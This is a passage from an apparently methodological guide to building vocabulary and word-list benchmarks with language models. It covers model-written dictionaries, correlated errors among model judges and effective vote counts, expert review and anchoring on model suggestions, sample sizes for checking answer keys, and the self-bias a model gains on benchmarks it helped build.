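To test whether the errors came from English, the researchers translated the invalid meanings that Llama models gave into English and checked them against an English dictionary. About 70% matched. This supports their explanation, but the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. The English words were chosen for their many meanings, and the grader was told to accept close matches, so some unrelated errors would also match.

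A builder who translates an English word list should have a native speaker check both the translations and the dictionary entries, and should record how many meanings each translated word has. Adding words chosen from each language's dictionary would show how much the results depend on starting from English.

### When a model wrote the dictionary

All these checks depend on the reference work being independent of the model, which is no longer always the case. OpenGloss is an English dictionary that anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano wrote its 150,101 entries and about 537,000 definitions in under four days for less than $1,000.

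Bommarito took 73,200 of OpenGloss's headwords from an existing list of American English. The other 76,901 came from a network of related terms that a model generated. If a builder looks up a model's candidate and finds it among these, the match shows only that another model produced the same term. OpenGloss also has entries for phrases such as *a lot of homework*, so a lookup would accept those too.

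Using OpenGloss as an answer key would be riskier still. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 1,000 entries and found problems with the synonyms in 29% of them. Bommarito thinks many of these complaints were too strict but accepts that some of the errors are real. OpenGloss also allows at most four meanings per part of speech, so *run* has six in all, and a grader that relied on it would reject many valid meanings. Bommarito does not present OpenGloss as an authoritative reference and advises checking entries against human-edited sources where precision matters.

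Frequency counts have a similar problem. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reports that Robyn Speer, the creator of wordfreq, has stopped updating it because so much online text now comes from models. Counts from newer web text would partly measure how often models use each word.

The frozen version of wordfreq is still available, and its age is an advantage, as it is for web2 and the older releases of WordNet. A language model cannot have suggested a word in a 1934 dictionary. But old sources lack new words. Bommarito lists *smartphone* and *cryptocurrency* among the words that OpenGloss has and WordNet 3.0, from 2006, does not. The new-word benchmark draws on the update logs of edited dictionaries for recent vocabulary. A builder can do the same after finding out how the editors choose and check their entries.

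## What it is worth when several models agree on a word

A dictionary lookup will not remove *ewe* from the list of young animals, so a person or a model has to judge what the words mean. Many builders use two or more models, on the theory that a word is more likely to belong on the list if several models accept it. Agreement helps only to the extent that the models make mistakes on different words, and most of the evidence shows that they often make mistakes on the same ones.

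### Four ways to combine verdicts

In a majority vote, each checker judges a candidate word separately, and the word goes on the list if more than half accept it. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) used such votes from three small models, each from a different company, to grade other models' answers. A unanimity rule drops a word after a single rejection, so it lets in fewer bad words but loses more good ones.

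Models can also review each other's work. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) did this in *KoAGE* to collect new Korean words for a benchmark. They ranked 3.9 million candidate forms by their similarity to new words that lexicographers had already catalogued, kept the top 2,000 and removed established vocabulary. A model then judged each remaining word from dated examples of its use and its frequency by year. A model from another company rechecked the first model's low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of its high-confidence ones. The system adjudicated any disagreements.

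An annotator who did not know the system's verdicts confirmed 95.5% of 200 accepted words as new, compared with 19% of the original top 2,000. That is high precision for a real word list, but it reflects the whole process, including the vocabulary filter and the dated examples, so it does not show how much the second model added. The annotator also saw the first model's definitions, which could make a doubtful word look more established.

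The last design is discussion among models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes ChatEval, in which several models with different personas debate the quality of a text over several turns, then vote or average their scores. Discussion may correct an error that one model detects. But once a model has seen another's verdict, its own verdict is no longer independent evidence, so a builder should save each model's verdict before the discussion starts.

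### The assumption behind voting

The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It covers a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If all voters have the same chance of being right, above 50%, and their errors are independent, a majority is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. With nine, it is right 98% of the time.

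Errors are independent if one voter's mistake on a word doesn't make another voter's mistake more likely. Language models that share much of their training text probably don't make independent errors, so two of them may both accept *ewe*.

The error correlation, written φ, measures this. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two checkers always err on the same words. If each checker accepts an invalid word with probability *p*, the chance that both accept it is:

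P(both accept) = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two checkers each accept an invalid word 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept it 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average in one study of nine models, both accept it 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16 = 10.2% of the time. Among 300 invalid candidates, both checkers would then accept about 31 instead of 12.

Requiring both checkers to agree also loses good words. Suppose there are 200 valid candidates as well, and each checker wrongly rejects 10% of them, with the same correlation:

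| Rule | Valid words kept (of 200) | Invalid words kept (of 300) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 180 | 60 | 75% |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 162 | 12 | 93% |
| Both must accept, correlation of 0.39 | 169 | 31 | 85% |

The second checker is still useful because it removes about half of the invalid words that the first one missed. But a builder who assumes the two checkers make independent errors will expect a list with 93% precision and publish one with 85%.

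### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. It compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, using only the questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give one third. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

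Models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also had more overlap in their errors, even after allowing for those factors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing checkers from different companies is therefore sensible, but they may still make the same mistakes.

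This measure is most relevant to answer keys. When two models write a wrong synonym for a rare word, a builder who compares their answers can notice the problem if the synonyms differ, but not if they are the same. For accept-or-reject checks, which have only one possible wrong verdict per word, the relevant measure is how often the checkers err on the same words.

The closest evidence on word meanings comes from the concept-spilling benchmark, where Badanin and colleagues found that four judge models each agreed with native speakers on 76–77% of verdicts but with each other on 85–93%. Two judges with 77% accuracy and independent errors would agree only about 65% of the time. The observed agreement implies an error correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, although this estimate counts any mistakes by the native speakers as errors shared by the models.

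### The effective number of votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a more intuitive figure. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a panel of correlated ones:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The formula comes from survey statistics, where ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers.

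In May 2026 Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

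All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, but independent errors would have made it right more than 99.9% of the time. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature changed almost nothing. Asking the models to reason first lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

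In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim made the same measurement on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Their ten judges were five small open models, each with two prompts. They also tested three leading models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, published the same month, Li, Yu and Li reported results for 32 models on three datasets of the kind Kohli used.

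| Panel | Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues, 32 models | 32 | not stated | 2.0–2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Li and colleagues also compared their panel with people more directly, by measuring how far the models' answers were from the full spread of answers given by 100 people. By that measure, the 32 models came as close as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. They projected that an unlimited number of similar models would come as close as 2.4 to 4.0 people.

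Groups of people share errors too. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten answers per item from the human pool and estimated that each panel was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That is about twice the figure for the models but still well below ten, partly because people disagree about the same ambiguous items.

### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of votes measures how much another opinion adds, not how accurate the opinions are, so a panel with few effective votes can still be the better one. In the September study, the three leading models were each right about 92% of the time, and the small models, with the simpler of the two prompts, about 66% of the time. With these error rates and correlations, the formula for two checkers implies that two leading models would both be wrong on about 5% of items and two small ones on about 16%.

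Mistakes in the reference labels can also inflate the correlation between models' errors, because accurate models will all appear to be wrong on a mislabeled item. Suppose two models make independent errors and each matches the labels 92% of the time. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the models' errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.3. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for their ten small-model judges, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But faulty labels could account for much more of the correlation among the leading models, which make few errors of their own.

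The average correlation can also hide a group of judges with the same bias. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on items where the wrong answer already had support from judges that tended to favor a response because of its position. The apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even as the majority became less reliable. On a word list, three of five checkers might similarly accept every job title as a gender word.

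### Whether a panel beats one good checker

A majority vote is usually more accurate than the average model on the panel and often less accurate than the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 0.75, the majority vote scored 0.843 and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

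The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so a builder who picked one model at random would probably have done worse than the vote. A builder who already knew which model was best would not have needed the other 14. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively had the knowledge. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of questions.

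In Kohli's tests, the panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset and its best member scored 71.8%. On the three other datasets, the best member scored 2.5 to 6.5 points higher than the panel. Giving more weight to the more accurate models barely helped, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested panels that take the median grade and found none that clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of graded answers. For 82 of 83 answers that Jev, a specialised decision model, graded wrongly with high confidence, the median grade from three language models was the same wrong grade.

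Other results favour panels. Verga and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts with people's on three sets of factual questions, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. On the first set, their panel scored 0.763, its three members scored 0.726 to 0.749, and the much larger GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel also came first on the second set and just behind its best member on the third (0.867 against 0.873). It cost less than one-seventh as much as GPT-4. Some of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score on the first set to 0.725.

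In two studies of text labelling, majority votes of several models generally agreed better with human labels than single models did. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared a majority vote of models with the average pairing of one model and one human coder. The vote raised agreement with the coders by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement. Taking a majority of the human coders instead raised it by 0.08, so voting helped about as much with models as with people. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which labelled harmful posts about US elections, found that votes of three models generally improved agreement with crowd workers, especially when the models came from different families. Five models did slightly worse than three.

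The strength of the members seems to explain some of the difference. The three judges on the 2024 panel were about equally good, whereas the models in the Colombian test ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, and the weaker ones could outvote the best. A somewhat weaker model may still be worth including if it makes different mistakes. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panels' errors more varied. They used the human labels to find these swaps, so a builder would need a trusted sample to do the same.

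### Sending disagreements to a person

Even a panel worth two votes can help an expert decide which words to read first. On Kohli's main dataset, the majority was right on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous items and 63.1% of the other 681. An expert who rechecked every item with any disagreement would read 68% of the items and find about 250 of the panel's 280 errors (90%). The saving is modest, but Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about. Checkers should disagree less often on a list with clear inclusion rules, which would leave the expert less to read.

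In the invented example, the two checkers with correlated errors disagree on about 81 of the 500 candidates. An expert who reads only those 81 can recover 22 valid words, so the list then has 191 of the 200 valid words. The 31 invalid words that both checkers accepted stay on the list, and the expert can discover this problem only by sampling the words both accepted. A random sample of 50 would contain about eight invalid words, enough to show that the list has a problem. The Korean project's random recheck of confident verdicts serves the same purpose, although a second model did the rechecking and could share the first one's mistakes.

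As with Humanity's Last Exam, disagreement between the models and the answer key can point to faulty items. *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) gave several models tests made for people, including one that mixes real Spanish words with invented ones. The models' answers led the researchers to discover that two of the supposedly invented words appear in some Spanish dictionaries. In the Colombian test, only one of the 15 models gave the listed answer to a question about tax penalties, and the researchers then found that one of the answer options read "thirty percent (10%)". Nearly every model also failed several other questions about a document that the prompt did not include.

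Models can also use each other's answers to correct an answer key. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had each model revise its key after seeing the other models' answers. The share of correct answers rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini.

### What a test on word lists would need

These error correlations were measured on sentence pairs, preferences between responses and questions with fixed options, not on decisions to accept or reject words for a list, and they vary with the task. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some of that 0.77 arises because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

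Words might give somewhat better results than Kohli's sentence pairs, because a rule such as "names the young of an animal" leaves less room for interpretation than many of those pairs do. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth 2.67 votes instead of 2.18. But with rare words or a language that has little text online, the models may lack the same knowledge, and their errors could be more correlated.

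A direct test would need several hundred candidate words with trusted verdicts. About half should be invalid, including near misses such as *ewe* as well as obvious mistakes. Two people should judge every word separately and then settle their differences, because a wrong reference verdict would look like an error shared by every checker that judged the word correctly. Each checker would then judge every word without seeing the other verdicts or the proposer's name. The results should give error rates and correlations separately for valid and invalid words, because wrong acceptances lower precision and wrong rejections lower coverage.

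The number of invalid words matters most. With 300, the difference between 12 and 31 shared acceptances is far too large to be chance, but with 50 the expected numbers are two and five, and chance could easily produce either. The age and religion lists that Görge and colleagues reviewed would be a good starting point because their annotator rejected half of the candidates, but a second person would also have to judge them.

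The same test could compare checkers given only the word with checkers also given a dictionary entry or dated examples, as in the Korean project. A dictionary entry might supply a fact that all the checkers lack, which another vote will not do.

Before relying on a panel of models for a new list, a builder can test it on a small labelled sample. Hossain and colleagues recommend using about 100 trusted labels to estimate the models' accuracy, look for shared errors and choose a voting rule. On eight sets of factual claims, their procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. For a word list, the 100 labelled words should include enough invalid ones, because with only ten, a builder would learn very little about what the models wrongly accept.

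## Expert review of a list that models have drafted

An expert can often quickly settle questions that dictionary lookups and panels of models leave open. *Jumper* means a sweater in Britain and a sleeveless dress in the United States, so an answer key with only one of these meanings would penalise a model that gives the other. *Spinster* fits the criteria for a list of words for women, but many people find it insulting. An expert can also tell whether an item fits the benchmark's purpose, and may notice that a whole kind of word is missing. Models can attempt these judgments too, but they often make the same mistakes as each other, so it makes sense for a person to do the last check.

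### What experts rejected

In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) left expert review until the last stage. Their benchmark tests whether models know what teachers of early reading need to know about a language, for instance that the letters *dh* in the Kiswahili word *fedha* stand for a single sound. The items are questions rather than words, but many have short answer keys like those in a vocabulary test. Language models extracted facts from curriculum documents, teacher guides and pupils' books, wrote questions about them and checked the questions. A program then used ten models' answers to select about 150 items per language, and experts read every selected item.

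| Language | Reviewer | Items read | Dropped | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | Pedagogy expert | 150 | 12 | 9 |
| Kiswahili | Early-literacy expert and native speaker | 138 | 3 | 10 |
| English | Pedagogy expert and native speaker | 140 | 3 | 7 |

Most of the items the first Kiswahili reviewer dropped were duplicates. Others gave away the answer, had more than one defensible answer, or tested the wrong thing, such as specialist linguistics that teachers don't need. The second reviewer still changed or dropped 13 of the 138 items (9%), mainly by adding correct answers missing from the key. The English items had only one review, which may partly explain why so few of them failed.

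These rates are far below the 56% of gender pairs that Görge and colleagues' single annotator rejected. The models here worked from textbooks, and the earlier stages had already removed many items.

However, experts who are brought in last may be unable to restore what earlier steps removed. The program's selection had removed every Kiswahili item for the lowest grade and 80% of those on pragmatics and discourse (how people use language in context), and the reviewers could only approve or correct what was left. A builder can reduce this risk by showing reviewers how many items of each kind there were before and after the cut.

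### Why reading the draft does not raise coverage

Deleting *ewe* and *mare* from the draft list of young animals would raise its precision to 100% but leave its coverage at 60%. To raise coverage, the reviewer has to think of the missing words, and seeing the draft may make that harder.

Psychologists call this effect part-list cuing. According to *Self-paced part-list cuing*, five decades of experiments have shown that people who study a list and then see some of its items often recall fewer of the remaining items than people who see none. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* reports that the effect also occurs in semantic memory, the general knowledge a person uses to name young animals. These are laboratory findings, so they don't show how much a draft would hinder an expert with reference books at hand.

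Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *The LLM Effect*, where four policy specialists listed the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without a model and produced 27 topics. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended with 12, because they mostly merged or removed its topics instead of adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that were missing from GPT-4's list, such as policing and surveillance. With two people per group, the difference could come from the individuals rather than from starting with GPT-4's list, and the shorter list may simply have broader topics.

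Experts can raise coverage by searching for words outside the draft list. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses new Korean words that lexicographers collected from newspapers over five years. A program, not a language model, extracted 1.6 million character strings that were missing from a standard dictionary, and filtering and expert review left 1,269 of them. The lexicographers also searched the newspapers for phrases such as "a neologism called x" and found another 516 words, 29% of the final list, which even a perfect review of the program's candidates would have missed.

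The easiest safeguard is to have the expert write a list before seeing the model's draft. The expert's list can also serve as the second sample in a capture–recapture estimate of how many words the draft is missing.

### How suggestions change reviewers' verdicts

Reviewers who see a model's verdict first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 quotes about COVID-19 and vaccination and chose its themes from a list of 20. A theme counted if at least three people chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's choices as plain text, as text labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

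Without suggestions, the majority's themes overlapped 40% with GPT-4's. With suggestions, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. The unaided group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while the group that saw plain-text suggestions applied it to 19.

The experiment shows that a reviewer's approval, and agreement between reviewers, are weaker evidence when the reviewers have already seen the model's answer. When a theme counted only if all five people chose it, the overlap with GPT-4 rose from 8% without suggestions to as much as 38% with them. GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The experiment can't show whether the labels got better or worse, because the themes are a matter of interpretation.

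GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the workers who received suggestions also had to rate them.

Experts also shift toward a model's suggestions. In the second part of their study, Choi and colleagues had the same four specialists assign the 20 topics to paragraphs, with GPT-4's suggestions for one document and without them for another. Their average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 0.44 without the suggestions and 0.72 with them. One specialist's agreement rose by only 0.03 and another's by 0.55, although some of that variation may come from the documents. This time the suggestions did save effort, as the three specialists with usable timings worked at 225 words a minute with them and 96 without.

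Where a correct answer exists, researchers can measure the harm directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made correct decisions much more likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

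To study which errors people miss, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 crowd workers ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested greenhouse-gas figure. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted the errors themselves, but told participants that an AI had extracted the figures. Participants caught 82% of the garbled numbers and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the task's written rules, even though the rules were on every screen. Reviewers of a word list may likewise spot a non-word such as *mentleman* at once but overlook a correctly spelled word that breaks an inclusion rule. Asking reviewers for a separate verdict on each rule might help, though Beck and colleagues did not test that.

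Participants with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. When participants had to type the correct figure for every suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer of both the wrong and the right suggestions, and their accuracy hardly changed (68% compared with 66%). A review form that requires a reason for every rejection but none for an acceptance could therefore lead reviewers to accept more words.

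### When suggestions help

Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, report a better result. Five trained annotators marked which words in 311 sentences of Brazilian television news evoke which "frames", or types of scene, such as buying or moving. They annotated some sentences by hand and for others corrected the output of a program based on a language model. The corrected output had 160 annotations per document instead of 129, and 81 distinct frames instead of 68. The average time per sentence fell from 15 minutes to 13, but seven of the 12 documents took longer with the program's help.

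The annotators accepted only about 7% of the program's annotations unchanged, so they did not just approve what they saw. However, more annotations are not necessarily better ones, and different people handled each document in the two conditions. The annotators could also search the full text for anything the program had missed, whereas a person reviewing a word list has no such text.

Models can also help find labels that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what sentences reveal about their speakers, and saw a model's labels only after choosing their own. The researchers used this procedure to recheck part of an earlier set of human labels, mostly cases where people and the model had disagreed. In this part, the earlier labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine categories, but their recall was often only about 0.5. For example, people had missed the label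 "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Recall was probably higher across the whole set, which had a smaller share of disputed cases.

### Choosing a review design

Having reviewers judge before they see the model's verdict keeps most of the benefit and avoids much of the anchoring. *Tampered ML* (2026) used this order to check flaws that researchers had planted in descriptions of experiments. Reviewers chose the sounder of two versions before learning what the flaw was, then judged whether the flaw was fair. *Thomson* (2026) similarly recommends that experts working in groups label items independently before discussing them, though this advice comes from practice rather than a controlled test.

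The expert could review the candidates in random order, mixed with some that the checkers rejected, without seeing the checkers' verdicts. Once the expert has judged them all, a program can show where the expert and the checkers disagree. The builder should save both the expert's first verdict on each word and the final one.

A second reviewer catches much of what one reviewer misses. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomised trial in which people screened abstracts for relevant medical studies. Single reviewers missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, and pairs missed 3%. If reviewers' errors were independent and a study stayed in when either reviewer accepted it, a pair would miss about 2%, so the errors seem to have been largely independent. The share of studies missed by a single reviewer can also vary widely.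 *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review in which single screening missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0 to 58%.

Items written by people also fail review. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, three professional linguists per language wrote sentences with and without grammatical errors. The two linguists who had not written a sentence reviewed it, and an objection from either one removed it. About 83% of the sentences passed, close to the 81% of GPT-4's questions that reviewers kept in the new-word benchmark, but the tasks and standards differed, so this is not a fair comparison of people and models.

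Reviewers could object to duplicates and poor explanations as well as wrong answer keys, so not all of the 17% of items that failed had wrong keys. The linguists were paid only for sentences that at least two of five models got wrong, and this kind of filter favours mislabelled items.

Burkert and colleagues let reviewers see each other's answers so that they would settle on a defensible label. The pass rate therefore can't be used to tell how much the second reviewer contributed. If the two judged independently, each would reject about 9% of the sentences to remove 17% in total (1 − 0.91² ≈ 17%). If one always copied the other, each would reject 17% and the second review would add nothing. Hiding the answers until both reviewers had finished would have shown which of these cases was closer to what happened.

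A builder can also plant known bad words in the list to measure how many a reviewer catches. The catch rate may be low. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which researchers planted nine major errors in medical papers, and 607 peer reviewers found 2.6 of them on average.

Suppose a builder plants 20 bad words and the reviewer rejects 15, a catch rate of 75%. If the reviewer also correctly rejects 60 of the real candidates, the models probably drafted about 80 bad words, and about 20 are still on the list. But with only 20 planted words, the true catch rate could be from 51% to 91%, so between 6 and 58 bad words might remain. The planted words should resemble the models' likely mistakes, like *ewe* rather than *table*.

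Planted words may do little to improve attention. People searching images often miss rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40% or more among untrained observers when no more than a tenth of the images contain a target. If reading works the same way, reviewers will become less reliable as the list gets cleaner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen. A builder with a limited budget should therefore pay for a second reviewer first and use planted words to measure how well both reviewers are doing.

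### How many answer keys to check

Checking a random sample of answer keys is cheaper than checking them all, but a small sample proves little. If a share *p* of the keys is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no wrong key is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the list of 429 rare words, where all 20 sampled entries passed, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%. The list could therefore still have about 60 faulty keys. Much larger samples are necessary for a stricter limit, especially if the reviewer finds any errors:

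| Errors found in the sample | Sample needed for a 5% limit | Sample needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every faulty key. If the reviewer catches only 75% of them, the 13.9% limit rises to 18.5%, or about 80 of the 429 keys.

The formula also treats the list as endless. In a list of 429 keys, an error-free sample of 193 is enough to show that fewer than 1% are wrong. At one minute per key, checking 193 would take a little over three hours and checking all 429 about seven. A list of a few hundred items is worth reading in full, because the extra four hours allow the builder to correct every error the reviewer finds instead of estimating how many might remain. With 20,000 keys, a full review would take about 333 hours and a sample of 299 about five, so it makes sense to start with the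 sample and review the rest only if the sample contains too many errors.

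## Why a model scores higher on a benchmark it helped to build

Errors in an answer key that get past the reviewer favor the model that wrote the key. Suppose models A and B would each score 90% on a 100-word vocabulary test with a correct key, but A writes the key and its ten wrong answers go into it. When A takes the test, it gives the same answers and scores 100%. B answers nine of those ten words correctly and loses a mark on each, so it scores 81%.

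A's extra score is self-bias. To measure it, Yuan and colleagues first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same benchmark, because one benchmark may simply be harder than another. They then compare two such relative scores:

relative score = model's accuracy / mean accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on a human-made benchmark

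In the example, A and B can serve as the reference models. Their mean on A's key is 90.5%, so A's relative score is 100 / 90.5 = 1.105. On a correct key, A's relative score is 90 / 90 = 1. A's self-bias is therefore 0.105, so A looks about 10% better than average when it is exactly average.

The measure does not detect any advantage that the reference models share. If B made the same ten mistakes as A, both would score 100% and A's self-bias would be zero, although the key would be just as wrong. Different companies' models often make the same mistakes, so a low self-bias is not evidence that a key is correct.

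In May 2025 Yuan and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model built one benchmark in mathematics and one in language understanding, and all seven took every benchmark. The human-made benchmarks used for comparison were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may show more or less self-bias.

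Some of the seven models did relatively badly on nearly every model-built benchmark. Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that these models had probably seen the human-made questions in training. This contamination would have raised the score that the formula subtracts. It does not affect the averages. The seven models were also the reference models, so their relative scores on the human-made benchmark always average exactly 1, however much any one of them gained from contamination.

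### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of a benchmark at a time to see how much each part contributes.

| Source of the advantage | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | The model answers human-written questions, and its answers become the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain (familiar subject matter) | The model writes the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini rewords and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
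| Language style | The model rewords human-written questions and the human key stays | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong keys matter most by a wide margin. The three mathematics figures add up to 0.137, more than the measured total of 0.103, so the sources overlap and the figures are not shares of the total.

The figure for subject matter is the least certain of the three. Estimating it calls for human annotators, but Yuan and colleagues considered that impractical for so many combinations and used o3-mini instead. Two of the seven tested models come from OpenAI, which also made o3-mini. If they make some of the same mistakes as o3-mini, part of their apparent advantage on familiar subjects comes from wrong answer keys.

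A model can gain from writing the answer key even when the key contains no mistakes. For the item *cub*, "bear" and "lion" are both right, but suppose the key accepts only one of them. Suppose also that model A answers "bear" 90% of the time and "lion" 10%, while model B answers "bear" 30% of the time and "lion" 70%. If A writes the key and later takes the test, its answer matches the key with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For B the probability is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so the average for the two models is 0.70. If one model writes the key and the other takes the test, the probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34.

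Yuan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The average gain from using a model's own key is proportional to a sum of squared differences between the models' answer probabilities, so it is never negative and is zero only if all the models answer with the same probabilities. The proof covers only the average across models, so an indecisive model can still score higher on another model's key. For example, if A always answers "bear" and B answers "bear" 60% of the time and one other word 40% of the time, B matches its own key 52% of the time and A's key 60% of the time.

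### Writing the test and grading it

A model can also help to build a benchmark by grading the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separately measured the effects of writing the texts for a translation benchmark and grading the translations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction. All three models translated every text, and each graded the translations of the texts it had written.

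Most of the results concern translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, for which models have comparatively little training text. The researchers chose such languages because the three models' translations from Chinese into English all scored close to the maximum, so bias could hardly raise the scores any further.

The table shows the average rank that each model received, where 1 is best and 3 is worst.

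| Model that wrote and graded the test | Rank of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank of GPT-4.1 | Rank of Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

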